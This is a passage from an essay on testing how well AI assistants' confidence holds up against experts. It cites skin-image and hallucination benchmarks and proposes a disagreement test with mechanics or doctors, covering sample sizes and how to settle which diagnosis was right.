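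*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used the images closest to what a phone assistant gets. It tested three cheaper commercial models on 78 sets of skin photos that people had taken themselves. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At the highest rating, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47%. These cases were harder than average, and flagship models might do better. None of these three studies included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

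There are at least figures on how often those newer models guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions from many fields and lets them decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that always guesses gets 100%, and one that always admits ignorance gets 0%.

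| Model | Guessing rate | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

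A model with a low guessing rate can also give fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of all questions right and, by the definition above, about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and was wrong on 7% of those, while Opus answered 83% and was wrong on 21%. Which is better depends on what happens when the model declines to answer. A user with a mechanic beside him can ask her instead, so he loses little when Carbon declines.

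Guessing rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. A developer who switches to a newer model can't assume that the old results still hold.

However, these are text questions about facts. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still fail to detect that the water pump is outside the photo. The rate also doesn't account for stated confidence, so a wrong answer given at 20% confidence counts the same as one given at 99%.

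### A test for disagreements with an expert

None of these tests includes a person on the spot who contradicts the model. A test that does could use finished repair jobs or medical cases with a reference diagnosis, the original photo, and the verdict of an expert who was there. The model would first use the photo to give a probability for each likely diagnosis, plus one for "something else". It would then give all the probabilities again after receiving the expert's verdict.

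Asking for the whole list matters because the model may change its diagnosis. One assistant may end with "hose, 41%" and another with "pump, 59%" when both put the hose at 41% and the pump at 59%. A test that recorded only the confidence in the final answer would score them differently.

Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model's first diagnosis and the expert's verdict were right:

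| Model's first diagnosis | Expert's verdict | What a good model does on average |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Becomes more confident |
| Right | Wrong | Loses no more confidence than the expert's record justifies |
| Wrong | Right | Moves most of the probability to the expert's diagnosis |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps some probability for a fault that neither has named |

The model's input doesn't show which group a case belongs to, so a tester shouldn't mark single cases as passes or failures. An assistant that lowers its confidence from 80% to 41% when the mechanic disagrees hasn't made a mistake just because the hose later turns out to be at fault. Resilience and corrigibility are measured on the second and third groups, and they show which way a model errs. To judge whether the 41% is right, a tester has to look at all the disagreement cases together.

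The tester would repeat each case in fresh conversations, changing one thing at a time:

- **The view.** The model gets the full file with test results, the user's photo, or a photo that leaves out the decisive part.
- **The expert's stated basis.** The model hears only her verdict, her verdict and what she did to reach it, or the actual reading she took.

That makes nine conversations per case. The stated basis for each verdict has to be true. If the tester attached "I tested the pump" to verdicts from mechanics who had only looked, those verdicts would be less accurate than they sounded, and a model that gave them the weight a real test deserves would seem gullible.

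Comparing the views would show whether confidence falls when evidence is missing. But more information doesn't always help. When Dolphin and Knowles added details such as age, symptoms and duration to the skin photos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the dermatologists more often and Gemini 3 Flash less often, on every measure.

Releasing the evidence in stages and recording the probabilities at each one would also be useful. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) does this for psychiatric cases. The leading models it tested were the most accurate but often diagnosed too early, and early diagnoses were less accurate than those made with enough information. Prompts meant to prevent this mostly made the models abstain too often.

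As in training, choosing disagreements for the test by who was right distorts the result. If the model was right in half the chosen cases and the expert in the other half, a model whose 41% confidence is accurate in real use would look 9 points underconfident, because it would be right in 50% of the test. The tester can still collect extra examples of a rare group, but should then weight each group's results by how often that group occurs in real use.

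### How many disagreements a test needs

Calibration needs to be reported separately for the cases where the assistant and the independent expert disagree. The assistant that always states 80% has a calibration error of zero over all 1,000 cases, but it is overconfident by 39 points when the expert disagrees.

A separate report leaves fewer cases to work with. For an observed share *p* among *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

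1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the assistant is right in 120 of 290 disagreements, or 41%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true figure probably lies between 35% and 47%. With only 30 disagreements, the margin would be about 18 points. The true figure could then be 25%, in which case the assistant should nearly always defer to the expert, or 55%, in which case it is right more often than not.

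If a model and an expert disagree in one case out of ten, a tester needs about 2,900 cases to collect 290 disagreements. Analyzing mechanics who tested the pump separately from those who only looked at it requires even more cases. Extra photos of the same car don't count as extra cases, because the model will probably misread them in the same way. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues allowed for this by calculating the margins of error for accuracy by patient rather than by slice.

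All nine conversations use the same cases, so easy and hard cases appear equally often in each. This makes comparisons between the conversations more precise, but it doesn't make the 41% figure more certain.

### Who decides which diagnosis was right

If the on-site expert supplies the reference diagnosis, every disagreement counts as the assistant's error. In the 1,000 cases, it would be marked right in none of the 290 disagreements, although it was right in 120. Its measured accuracy would be 71%, the rate at which the two agree, instead of 80%. The 30 cases in which both gave the same wrong diagnosis would count as successes. A developer who trained on such labels would teach the assistant to give up its diagnosis whenever an expert objects.

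A panel that is only partly influenced by the expert also skews the results. If it reads her notes before deciding, and wrongly sides with her in a third of the disagreements that the assistant got right, the measured share of disagreements the assistant got right would fall from 41% to 28%.

The alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Reference | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Doesn't depend on either side's opinion | Treatment can change it, and many complaints clear up whatever caused them |
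| Laboratory confirmation | Often the closest to the truth | Exists mostly for cases that someone found suspicious |
| Panel of experts | Possible for every case | Members may have only the photos, and may disagree |
| Repair result | Quick, and the shop usually has it already | A repair can work for the wrong reason, and some customers never come back |

A test that checks diagnoses only against laboratory results can miss cases where the assistant was right and the expert was wrong. If a dermatologist suspects melanoma and the assistant doesn't, she will probably order a biopsy, and the test will include the case. If the assistant suspects melanoma and she is sure the mole is harmless, there may be no biopsy. The test would then include her false alarms but leave out cancers that only the assistant suspected. Following up for a year or two with patients who had no biopsy would find some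 of those cancers.

Panels that work from photos can be inconsistent. Dolphin and Knowles compared each of three dermatologists with the combined ranking of the other two. The dermatologist's first choice matched the top of that ranking only 28.6% of the time, although at least one of the listed diagnoses overlapped 74.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash matched the top choice 29.1% of the time, so it was about as good as a dermatologist at predicting what two others would put first. This doesn't measure how often its diagnosis was correct.

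A panel for a disagreement test should therefore see the full file, including any later test results. Unlike the reviewers in the Cedars-Sinai study, the panel should not know which diagnosis came from the assistant and which from the expert.

A repair doesn't always show whose diagnosis was right. If a mechanic replaces the pump and the leak stops, the pump was probably at fault, unless she also tightened a hose clamp. If the leak continues, her diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, but the assistant's wasn't necessarily right. If she replaces the pump and the hose together, the result can't settle the dispute. Shops could make the results clearer by changing one part at a time where practical, testing the old part on a bench, and checking the car again after a month.

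Some cases will stay unresolved whichever reference the tester uses. Dropping them would make the test easier, because the remaining cases are likely to be clearer. The tester can instead report how many cases were unresolved and calculate the result twice, first assuming the expert was right in all of them and then assuming the assistant was.

### Benchmarks for repairs and trades

A search for repair benchmarks finds tests of related skills, but none that scores an assistant's confidence in diagnosing a car, a boiler or a household appliance, with or without a technician who disagrees.

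One related skill is following instructions. In *From Instructions to Assistance*, Toschi, Brunello and colleagues (2026) matched videos of people assembling 53 pieces of IKEA furniture with 1,228 steps in the manuals. They tested whether open models could track progress, recognize the current step and find the right page. They also list other collections of assembly videos with labels for the mistakes people make. Recognizing a skipped screw is useful, but it is a different task from working out why a machine has stopped.

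*Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing building defects from pictures, comes closest to covering a trade. It points out that existing collections of facade photos use inconsistent categories for defects. A repair benchmark would have to solve the same problem, since one shop may write "pump" on the invoice where another writes "pump seal".

Repair diagnoses are easier to test than medical ones in one respect, because researchers can create the fault themselves. The economists who took prepared computers and cars to repair shops, for example, already knew the faults. A tester could loosen a drain hose on a working washing machine, have several people photograph the leak with their phones, and pay technicians who don't know the cause to examine the machine. This would provide a known correct diagnosis, realistic photos and real expert verdicts.

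Faults created for a test would be simpler than natural ones. An old washing machine may have a loose hose, a worn door seal and a weak pump all at once, and the faults that mislead good technicians are probably ones a researcher wouldn't think to create. The choice of faults would also affect how often the assistant is right when it disagrees with the expert. Deliberate faults are therefore best for checking whether a model responds sensibly to missing evidence and to an expert's findings, but how often it is right has to be measured on finished jobs.
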